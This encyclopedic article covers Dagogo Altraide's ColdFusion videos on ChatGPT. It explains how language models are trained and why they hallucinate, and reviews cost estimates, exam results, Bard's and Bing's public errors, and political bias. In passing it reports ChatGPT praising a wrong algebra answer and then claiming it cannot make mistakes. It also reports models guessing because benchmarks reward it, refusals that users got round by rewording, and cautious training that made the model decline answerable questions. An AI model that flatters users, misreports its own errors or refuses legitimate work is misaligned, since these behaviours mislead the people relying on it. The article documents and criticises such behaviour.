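# Dagogo Altraide's ColdFusion videos on ChatGPT and the generative AI boom

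## The channel, and how ChatGPT produces its answers

ColdFusion is a YouTube channel of narrated documentaries about technology, business and the history of science. Dagogo Altraide writes and narrates them from Perth, Australia. Between late 2022 and mid-2024, he made several videos about ChatGPT and competing products from Google and Microsoft. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is a chatbot, a program that people use by conversing with it. It is one kind of generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request.

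The channel's account dates from 3 December 2007, according to vidIQ's *ColdFusion YouTube Channel Stats*. When Tubefilter (2017) interviewed Altraide, he had just over 1.3 million subscribers. CreatorDB's *ColdFusion* lists 5.22 million as of 9 July 2026.

Altraide told Tubefilter that a news video took him about three days of research and a company history up to two weeks. Two of his AI videos came out three days apart in February 2023, so they were probably at the quick end of that range. When material is technical, he asks himself, "Okay what are they ACTUALLY saying?" He tries to keep every scene to five seconds or less, and wants viewers to be able to roughly follow the video with the sound off.

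He also wrote *New Thinking* (2019), a 280-page history of innovation told through inventors. With Tawsif Akkas he hosted a weekly podcast, Through The Web, which had reached 83 episodes by July 2024, according to Podstatus' *Through The Web* (2024). One episode from February 2023 covered Microsoft's Bing chatbot for about nineteen minutes.

Seven videos carry his main coverage of ChatGPT and its rivals. The dates and running times come from TheTVDB's *ColdFusion* (2020), a user-edited database, which puts the channel's average at 15 minutes:

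- 16 December 2022: *It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)*, 26 minutes
- 6 February 2023: *Google Panics Over ChatGPT (The AI Wars Have Begun)*, 18 minutes
- 9 February 2023: *Google Embarrasses Themselves (A.I. War Is Heating Up)*, 18 minutes
- 20 February 2023: *ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem*, 18 minutes
- 27 March 2023: *AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think (GPT-4 and beyond)*, 25 minutes
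- 18 May 2023: *Google Strikes Back (The AI Wars)*, 17 minutes
- 20 May 2024: *ChatGPT Can Now Talk Like a Human*, 22 minutes

Altraide explains ChatGPT to his viewers in the first of these. OpenAI's own publications allow a fuller account.

### Predicting the next word

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and so able to write. Give such a model the words "The capital of Australia is" and it computes a probability for every word that might follow. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

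| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.86 |
| Sydney | 0.07 |
| a | 0.03 |
| located | 0.02 |
| all other words together | 0.02 |

The program picks one word at random, using these numbers as the odds, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It writes whole essays this way. With these odds, it would pick "Sydney" about seven times in a hundred, and the sentence would read as smoothly as the correct one.

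The probabilities come from training. The model receives a passage from its training text, assigns probabilities to the next word, and is penalised by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If that word is "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.86, or 0.15. If it is "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.07, or 2.66, and training nudges the model towards "Sydney". Over an enormous number of such corrections, the model's probabilities come to resemble those of the text, but nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or false.

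Real models work with fragments called tokens, which may be shorter than a word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A later DeepSeek model, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, correctly answers 1.

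### Training on human rankings

A model that has only learned to continue text makes an awkward assistant. It may respond to an exam question with another question, because web pages often list exam questions one after another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the remedy that OpenAI later applied to ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or human feedback training for short, adjusts a model towards answers that people ranked higher. The researchers started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), and called the result InstructGPT.

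OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write good example answers to prompts, the requests that users type in. Some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used at this stage came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these examples.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Only the differences between these numbers matter. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts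 the scores so that these percentages fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an optimisation algorithm shifted the language model's probabilities towards higher-scoring answers. Working without human graders at this step is cheap, but the language model can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the model that had learned from the example answers. If the new model makes a given answer four times as probable as the old one did, the penalty is ln 4, about 1.39, times a constant that the researchers choose.

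The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should only use information from the supplied text, 21% of the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The reward model learned to predict approval by a particular group of people, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

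For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) used the same methods with slightly different data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the starting model came from the newer GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. First, reinforcement training had no source of truth to check answers against. Second, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Third, trainers based their example answers on their own knowledge, but the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned. For example, if a trainer's answer includes a date that was not in the model's training text, the model learns to produce dates even when it has no information about them.

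### Why the model makes things up

A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a model that is false or has no basis. Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. When asked for the title in May 2025, ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year and a plausible, invented title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

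Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such errors back to the first stage of training, before any human feedback. They do so by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and a program has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and as false otherwise. The researchers prove that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

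error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

For birthdays, the middle term is about 0.005, which is the two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") divided by the 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at the threshold, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. So a model that misclassifies 20% of birthday claims will write a wrong date at least about 39% of the time.

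How well a model can sort depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows one, but birthdays follow no pattern. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of pet photographs, which a program can learn to label "cat" or "dog" but no program, however advanced, could learn to label with the pet's birthday.

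The paper gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, a good estimate of the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text helps estimate how many never appear. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears very often, but they are more likely to get a date wrong if it appears only in a single obituary.

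The 20% figure is rounded, because the theorem subtracts a further term that shrinks as the data grow. Even with δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. But the proof assumes error-free training text. Real web text repeats many falsehoods, and models copy some of them.

Falsehood is hard to define in theories of this kind. In an earlier version, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper starts instead from a division of statements into valid and erroneous. It still doesn't account for half-truths or distinguish a slip from a dangerous mistake.

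Even so, hallucination is not inevitable in a finished chatbot, because a model can always answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely do so because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

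A model that can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions scores 60 if it responds "I don't know" to the rest. An equally capable model that guesses at the other 40 and gets a quarter of them right scores 70, so it ranks higher despite giving its user 30 false answers.

The proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Under this rule, the guessing model's score drops from 70 to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the cautious model's score stays at 60.

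OpenAI published results for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, that show the same reversal. The last column applies a charge of one point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%:

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Usual score | Score with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

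The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model under the usual scoring, but makes nearly three times as many errors. With the penalty for wrong answers, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. However, neither had been told of a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if they had.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Connecting a model to a search engine reduces hallucination, but when the search finds nothing useful, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

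This second half of the argument has less support than the first. Simple arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but the claim that this explains why chatbots go on hallucinating is an inference about how developers choose and tune their models. The researchers did not test it by retraining a model under different grading. It also fits the ChatGPT of 2022 only loosely, because the reward in its training came from human rankings rather than right-or-wrong grading. Those rankings may have had a similar effect, though, since OpenAI noted at the launch that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

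## The first ChatGPT video, December 2022

*It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)* came out sixteen days after ChatGPT. Altraide presents the chatbot as an early look at a multi-billion-dollar industry, but warns that it gets things wrong and would cost too much to run for billions of people. This account is based on two machine-written summaries, by TwinMind and Summify, which agree on the outline. Most of the detail comes from TwinMind's.

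### The case for excitement

ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the figure on Twitter on 5 December, and Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News*, a set of university teaching slides, reproduces the post. The video compares the five days with two and a half months for Instagram, ten months for Facebook and 41 months for Netflix. Altraide sees a clear demand for software that can answer open-ended questions without a programmer scripting the replies. The comparison slightly favours ChatGPT, since anyone could try it for free while Netflix sold subscriptions. But the growth continued, and LIMSWiki gives 100 million monthly users two months after the release and 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

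Many of the video's examples are everyday chores. A literacy mentor set up an email account in which a GPT model rewrote clumsy messages as business correspondence. It turned one ungrammatical line, telling Sally that Dave would start work at her place on Monday, into a polite, properly formatted email. Someone else used ChatGPT to contest a parking fine for entering the wrong number plate, and won. Another user wanted to lose 15 pounds in three months. The chatbot estimated how many calories the user burned in a day, calculated the deficit needed, and wrote a weekly meal plan with recipes and a shopping list.

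Altraide considers programming one of ChatGPT's particular strengths. Fortune separately reported that Amjad Masad, a software executive, asked ChatGPT to debug his code, and it did. Students were using ChatGPT to finish computer science assignments in minutes. It was weaker at essays, at least in the video's example, where an economics professor tested it and ranked its essay in the bottom fifth of the class.

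The video suggests that this kind of help could let one person do the work of ten. Altraide expects AI to assist professionals at first and eventually to reduce the number of workers many fields need. Altman had been more restrained in an interview the video draws on, where he spoke of tools that make engineers and scientists "twice as productive".

Lifeboat's copy of the video description links to that interview, which Reid Hoffman of the venture capital firm Greylock conducted. Chartable dates the recording to August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. In Hoffman's transcript, *AI for the Next Era*, Altman predicts "a small handful of fundamental large models" that other companies build on. He doubts that startups training their own models will last, and expects a "middle layer" of firms that tune an existing model for uses such as medicine or operating a computer. Each firm's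 version would keep improving with data from its own users, which would give the firm a lasting advantage.

The video describes another layer of adaptation, using law as its example. A base model supplies general knowledge and reasoning, a legal startup teaches it case law and how to draft documents, and a law firm adapts the startup's product to its own work.

The bottom layer is more crowded than Altman expected. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, names two models as the best that anyone could download at the time, one of them from Mistral, a French startup that trains its own models. By July 2026, cheaper Chinese models were pressuring OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic to justify their prices, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

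Altraide also thinks the Information Age, in which computers and the web made information available, is giving way to a Knowledge Age, in which AI makes sense of it. Knowledge takes skill and understanding, which AI may only mimic, but he suggests that mimicry may be enough.

Mimicry seems to be enough when the user can check the result. Dave can see whether his email is polite, and a programmer can run the code to see if it works. But people usually ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell mimicry from understanding.

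### What ChatGPT got wrong

In the video's example of a hallucination, ChatGPT answered that a kilogram of beef weighs more than a kilogram of compressed air, and confidently explained why. They weigh the same. ChatGPT was trained to predict likely text, and text comparing meat with air would nearly always describe the meat as heavier, which probably caused the error. Altraide advises against using ChatGPT for important factual questions.

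Chatbots made other basic mistakes besides the beef answer. techyes lists "which is heavier, 10kg of iron or 10kg of cotton?" among the basic questions they failed. Gernsbacher's slides include a longer exchange showing that asking ChatGPT to confirm an answer was a poor way to check it. Casey Fiesler asked ChatGPT for a practice algebra problem and received 2x + 5 = 15. Fiesler deliberately gave the wrong answer, x = 4, and ChatGPT replied "Well done!" It then confirmed that 8 + 5 = 15, and only changed its answer to 13 when Fiesler asked whether 8 + 5 "actually" equals 15. When Fiesler asked why it had made the mistake, it replied that it was "not capable of making mistakes".

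The video also points out that ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021 and that it couldn't browse the web. Scrapbox's *GPT 3.5* quotes OpenAI's statement that the training data for the GPT-3.5 series came from before the last quarter of 2021, so the model was more than fourteen months out of date when the video came out. Newer models still have a cutoff (30 April 2026 for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), but a chatbot that can search the web can look up later events.

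Altraide also complains that ChatGPT was slow, humourless and long-winded, reused the same phrases, and sometimes declined a task but performed it when the user reworded the request. In its launch post, OpenAI had already admitted to the wordiness, the repeated phrases and the sensitivity to phrasing. The post also showed an improvement over the older InstructGPT, which, when asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, wrote that he was "very excited to be here", while ChatGPT wrote that he died in 1506.

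### Misuse and China's labelling rule

Altraide's main example of AI-made misinformation is an imitation New York Times website. Its makers prompted the AI with tweets, had it write a full article from each, and assembled the articles into a realistic-looking site. Only TwinMind gives these details. Summify mentions only convincing fake news articles.

In another example, ChatGPT found exploitable flaws in the code of a contract on Ethereum, a blockchain. An honest programmer would want to find these flaws too, so no one can tell from the request alone whether the user means harm. Users also got round the model's refusals, and Altraide thinks the system is too open-ended for OpenAI to control every use.

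Altraide then turns to China, which was introducing rules for AI-generated content that month. According to TwinMind's summary, publishers would need government approval for machine-generated content, accounts using AI would have to be tied to an identity, and all AI-generated content would need a clear label. Altraide finds the rules heavy-handed but supports the labels, because he thinks people should know when a machine made what they are reading.

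Labels make most sense for publishers who want to obey the law. Someone who builds a counterfeit newspaper is already hiding where the articles come from and is unlikely to label them. Tying accounts to an identity would probably do more to stop that person, but would also make anonymous use harder for everyone else.

### Was ChatGPT 100 times smaller than GPT-3?

According to TwinMind, the video describes ChatGPT as 100 times smaller than GPT-3 but better. This looks like a finding about InstructGPT misapplied to ChatGPT. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's, although that model is about 135 times smaller.

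"Better" is also too broad a word for that result. The contractors mostly judged answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. The researchers classified about 46% of such requests as text generation, 11% as brainstorming and only 12% as open questions. Human feedback made the small InstructGPT model much better at following instructions, but apparently no more truthful. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

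For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's launch post gives no parameter count, only that the underlying GPT-3.5 model finished training in early 2022. Various numbers have circulated since:

- **20 billion.** A Forbes article gave this figure in February 2023. Microsoft researchers repeated it in a paper that October, and The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* covered it as a "leak". The researchers then withdrew the paper. SomeOddCodeGuy, in *Clearing up confusion*, quotes their notice, which calls the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture".
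- **175 billion.** Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes a study that lists ChatGPT at roughly this size, the same as GPT-3.
- **355 billion.** This number appeared in the Japanese science magazine Newton, among other places. The writer of Okumura Lab's *GPT-3.5のパラメータ数の謎* ("The mystery of GPT-3.5's parameter count") asked the editors for their basis, and they replied that they had found no official one.

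A model 100 times smaller than GPT-3 would have 1.75 billion parameters. Even the lowest of these guesses is more than eleven times that.

The general idea that a smaller model can beat a larger one has proved much more accurate. Erdil reports that by December 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) scored higher overall than the original GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion. The Llama and Mistral models are also smaller than GPT-3, and their sizes are public.

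But Erdil gives different reasons from Altraide, who calls human involvement in training the real breakthrough. Erdil says companies now train small models on far more text than they used to, because small models cost less to run. Companies also use large models to train smaller ones, a technique called distillation.

### The $425 million estimate

Altraide doubts that ChatGPT could replace Google search at 2022 costs. Google handled 8.5 billion searches a day, and answering them all with AI at 5 cents each would cost $425 million a day, or about $155 billion a year.

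The multiplication is right, but the 5-cent figure is uncertain. TwinMind describes it as an estimate within a range of single-digit cents. Altman spoke of "a couple or more cents per conversation", according to Inquirer Business (2023), and a conversation can contain several answers. If a conversation costs 2 cents and contains four answers, each answer costs half a cent, and the daily cost falls to $42.5 million. The calculation is also based on every search needing a newly written answer, although many people use Google only to find a website.

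Other estimates from the time were just as rough. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland estimated that ChatGPT cost $100,000 a day to run, or $3 million a month (Fortune, 2023). At 5 cents an answer, that would pay for two million answers a day, or two for each of the first million users, which roughly fits Altraide's figure. A tweet in Gernsbacher's slides gives the figure as $3 million a *day*, perhaps a garbled version of Goldstein's monthly total.

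The video also says that an AI answer costs 10 to 100 times as much as an ordinary search. In February 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an AI exchange probably cost ten times as much as a standard search and that the cost would fall quickly, according to VOA.

Willison noted in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that in March 2023 OpenAI began selling access to ChatGPT's model at a tenth of the price of its previous best GPT-3 model. The table below redoes Altraide's sum with OpenAI's 2026 prices for its three GPT-6 models, using a question of 100 tokens and an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. Newer models often write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for this as output. The last column therefore adds ten reasoning tokens for each visible one, a ratio Erdil uses as an illustration.

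| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One answer | 8.5 billion answers | 8.5 billion answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altraide's estimate, 2022 | – | 5 cents | $425 million | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | $1.8 million | $19 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.42 cents | $36 million | $376 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 2.1 cents | $179 million | $1.9 billion |

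Without reasoning, the cheapest model would answer every search for less than a two-hundredth of Altraide's figure. With reasoning, Sol costs close to his estimate, and Astra costs over four times as much. So the objection no longer applies to short, simple answers, but it still partly applies to the most capable models.

These are the prices customers pay, whereas Altraide was estimating what the answers cost OpenAI. The two may not be far apart for simple work, since OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's delivery costs at "cents per million tokens". The lowest prices are also still falling. Axios reported that OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by roughly 80% in July 2026, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs half that or less.

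Altman makes a stronger claim about this trend in a 2025 essay that Willison quotes. He writes that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o. The second number looks wrong, because Erdil lists GPT-4 at $60 per million output tokens and GPT-4o at $10, a sixfold drop.

### The two-year forecast, and the warnings that remain

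Altraide describes ChatGPT as being in its infancy and expects major improvements within two years. The forecast was right, though "major improvements" is vague enough that it would have been hard to get wrong. When Erdil's article appeared on 13 December 2024, three days before the two years were up, several models were both better and cheaper than the original GPT-4, which had itself written much better text than ChatGPT's first model. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most 55 for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, so the complaint about slowness was becoming outdated.

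Factual reliability has improved less than speed and price. As a rough check, in OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong 54% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 76% for the older o4-mini. The questions are hard, so these rates don't show how often the models are wrong in everyday use. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often, not because it answered more questions correctly. Altraide's advice about important facts therefore still seems sound, at least when the chatbot gives no source that the user can check.

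His warning about imitation news sites matters more now that text is cheap to generate. At 5 cents an article, $50 would have bought a thousand articles in 2022. At GPT-6 Luna's price, it buys about 77,000 articles of 1,000 words (about 1,300 tokens) each.

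## Google, Bing and political bias: the videos of February 2023

In February 2023, Altraide made three videos in two weeks about what might happen if chatbots replaced web search. By the time the last one came out, Google and Microsoft had both presented chatbots that made mistakes in public, and he had turned from the companies' rivalry to whether people could trust the answers.

### Why ChatGPT threatened Google

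*Google Panics Over ChatGPT*, released on 6 February, starts with how Google makes money. According to TwinMind's machine-written summary, on which this account of the video relies, Google had 90% of the search market and earned 60% of its revenue from search advertising. Someone who searches for running shoes sees advertisements next to the links, and the advertiser pays if that person clicks on one. If a chatbot recommends a pair and explains why, the person has little reason to click on anything. Copying ChatGPT would therefore hurt Google's own business, and each answer would cost more than an ordinary search.

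Journalists had seen the threat to Google early. Carpenter's *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (2022) appeared five days after ChatGPT's release.

Google declared an internal emergency, a "code red". TheTVDB's description of the video attributes this to ChatGPT, while TwinMind's summary attributes it to Microsoft's plan to build ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. Google invited its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped down in 2019, to a meeting about adding a chatbot to search. Brin asked for access to the code of LaMDA, Google's language model. The company was working on about 20 AI projects, including image generators and MusicLM, which turns humming into music in various styles.

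Microsoft had much less search advertising to lose. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and added $10 billion in January 2023. In return, it would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and then hold a 49% stake. Altraide contrasts these terms with OpenAI's original commitment to openness.

Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which made headlines in June 2022 when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. But the company worried about safety and its reputation, so it released little, and some frustrated researchers left to found startups. Altraide finds it ironic that Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT runs on, in 2017. A transformer weighs all the earlier words when it predicts the next one. To continue "Sally lent Dave her umbrella, and he forgot to give it back to", it needs to draw on "Sally" at the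 start of the sentence. Publishing the design helped Google's competitors, but it doesn't explain why they released a popular chatbot first, since Google had the same design and a working model.

The video quickly became outdated. In it, Altraide expected the new Bing at the end of March and described Google's chatbot as an internal test called "Apprentice Bard". Google announced Bard the day the video was released, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day.

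The video also quotes the creator of Gmail, who wrongly predicted that ChatGPT would destroy Google within two years. Google is still one of the leading AI developers in 2026. In December 2025 it was OpenAI that had a "code red", as Google released stronger Gemini models, according to Metacast's *OpenAI "Code Red," Gemini 3 Deep Think, Recursive Self-Improvement, ChatGPT Ads* (2025). *Despite a rocky start* (Sraders, 2023) reported a more accurate view from Gaurav Gupta, an investor at Lightspeed Venture Partners, who thought Google might have the edge.

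The forecast was more accurate about search pages than about Google. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes a Google search bar that gives AI-written answers instead of links. The list of links was vulnerable, but Google replaced it with its own product.

### Did ChatGPT pass the exams?

The video says ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam and the US bar exam, and got a B on a Wharton MBA paper. The original studies support the Wharton claim fairly well, the medical claim only partly, and the bar claim not at all. TwinMind may have dropped some qualifications that Altraide made.

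For the medical exam, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, used about 350 official sample questions from the exam's three steps, leaving out any that needed an image. They put each question to ChatGPT in three formats, and physicians graded the answers as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. In the table, the first percentage counts indeterminate answers in the total and the second leaves them out:

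| Format | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiple choice | 36.1 / 55.8 | 56.9 / 59.1 | 55.7 / 61.3 |
| Multiple choice with reasons | 41.2 / 64.5 | 49.5 / 52.4 | 59.8 / 65.2 |
| Open question | 45.4 / 75.0 | 54.1 / 61.5 | 61.5 / 68.8 |

The pass mark is about 60%. ChatGPT reached it in six of the nine cases if indeterminate answers are excluded from the total, but in only one if they are included. A medical student can't exclude unanswered questions, so the lower numbers seem the fairer comparison. Kung and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold".

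A second study, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, found a similar spread. ChatGPT scored 64.4% and 57.8% on free practice questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners for Steps 1 and 2, but only 44% and 42% on questions from AMBOSS, a study service for medical students.

Text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, failed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) tested the model only on this part, which usually makes up half of the total score, and not on the essays or practical tasks. With the best of the prompts and settings tried, the model got 50.3% right. Random guessing would get 25%, the average student gets 68%, and roughly 60% is enough to pass in many states. The model reached the average passing rate in only two subjects, evidence and torts (the law of civil wrongs).

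Still, the correct answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and Bommarito and Katz expected a language model to pass this part soon. GPT-4 later did better, but researchers disagreed about its ranking on the whole exam. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Katz and colleagues put it near the 90th percentile, while a reanalysis by Martinez put it at the 68th among July test-takers and the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it was only at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys.

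In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT final exam questions from one Wharton course, operations management, and graded the answers himself, awarding a B to B−. ChatGPT earned an A+ for finding the slowest step in an iron ore plant, because it worked out that a reactor holding 200 tons for four hours can process 50 tons an hour.

ChatGPT did worse on a question about a cranberry plant. Five docks that each unload a 75-barrel truck in eight minutes can handle 2,812.5 barrels an hour, but ChatGPT calculated 300. It then correctly named the dryer as the bottleneck, even though the dryer handles 600 barrels an hour and the docks were slower by ChatGPT's own figures. On a question about voters queueing at a kiosk, the standard formula gives an average wait of 25 minutes, and ChatGPT answered 50. Terwiesch found that hints often helped it correct itself, but a user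 needs to know the subject to give them.

### Bard's telescope and Bing's demonstration

Google's promotional video for Bard showed a user asking which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. Bard answered, among other things, that Webb had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet beyond the solar system. But a ground-based telescope in Chile had photographed such a planet in 2004, as Bove (2023) points out in *A robot's $100 billion error*. Webb launched seventeen years later.

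Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell from $108 to about $99 on 8 February, cutting its value by roughly $100 billion. Investors may have been reacting to both the telescope error and Google's event in Paris that day, where the company said little new about Bard. VentureBeat called the event a muted response to Microsoft's presentation the day before. Google told Bove that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing.

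Vice's *Bing's ChatGPT-Powered Search Has a Misinformation Problem* (2023) defends the sentence as technically correct, because Webb did take the first image of one particular planet. But "the very first pictures of a planet" can also mean that nobody had photographed any planet outside the solar system before, which is false. The defence is weak because a nine-year-old, or nearly anyone else, would read the phrase that way, and Vice itself calls the wording misleading.

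Microsoft's demonstration of Bing contained more errors, but people took longer to notice them. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, found that Bing got most of the numbers wrong when it summarised a financial report by the clothing company Gap, and that it invented descriptions of bars and restaurants. It also listed noise and weak suction as drawbacks of a pet vacuum cleaner, though the article it cited mentioned neither, according to TechRadar's *Bing's ChatGPT-powered search engine is making stuff up and throwing tantrums*. Microsoft replied that it had used a preview version and expected mistakes. Bard's error was probably easier to spot because anyone could check it with one search, while checking Bing's summary meant opening Gap's accounts.

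Altraide's *Google Embarrasses Themselves* came out on 9 February, the day after the share price fell. TheTVDB's description mentions only the "chaos" of the AI war between the two companies, so it is unclear what he thought of Bard's sentence. He probably didn't cover Bing's errors, which Vice reported the following week. Even his 20 February video may have omitted them, because Video Highlight's machine-written summary mentions false information from Google's LaMDA but not the mistakes in Microsoft's demonstration.

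### What a screenshot can show about bias

In his 20 February video, *ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem*, Altraide asks what happens when people put political questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine. He worries that a single written answer would present one point of view and hide the others. This account is based on Video Highlight's summary.

The examples show bias in different directions. In one, ChatGPT wrote a formula that rated airline passengers as riskier if they came from or had visited Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan or North Korea. In another, its code classed someone as a good scientist if they were white and male. The video also cites the Daily Mail's complaint that ChatGPT usually refused to tell jokes about women and minorities, and praised Democrats but not Republicans.

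The best-known example of the last complaint involved poems. Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, reports that ChatGPT refused to write about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" because it did not produce partisan content, but described Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk called this a serious concern. However, the two requests were worded differently in Guynn's account, and a fair test would change only the name.

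Even with identical wording, one pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because ChatGPT picks its words partly at random. Suppose it refuses half of all requests for a poem about a politician, whoever the politician is. If 1,000 people each ask once for a Trump poem and once for a Biden poem, about 250 will get only the Biden poem and another 250 only the Trump poem. Either group could post screenshots that look like proof of bias. If one person repeated the pair ten times and got only the Biden poem every time, luck would be a poor explanation, since the odds would be about one in a million.

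Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a more careful check. In mid-April 2023, its researchers gave ChatGPT the same request for both presidents and confirmed that it wrote about Biden but not Trump. In early May it wrote about Trump too. The original complaint had some basis, but ChatGPT kept changing.

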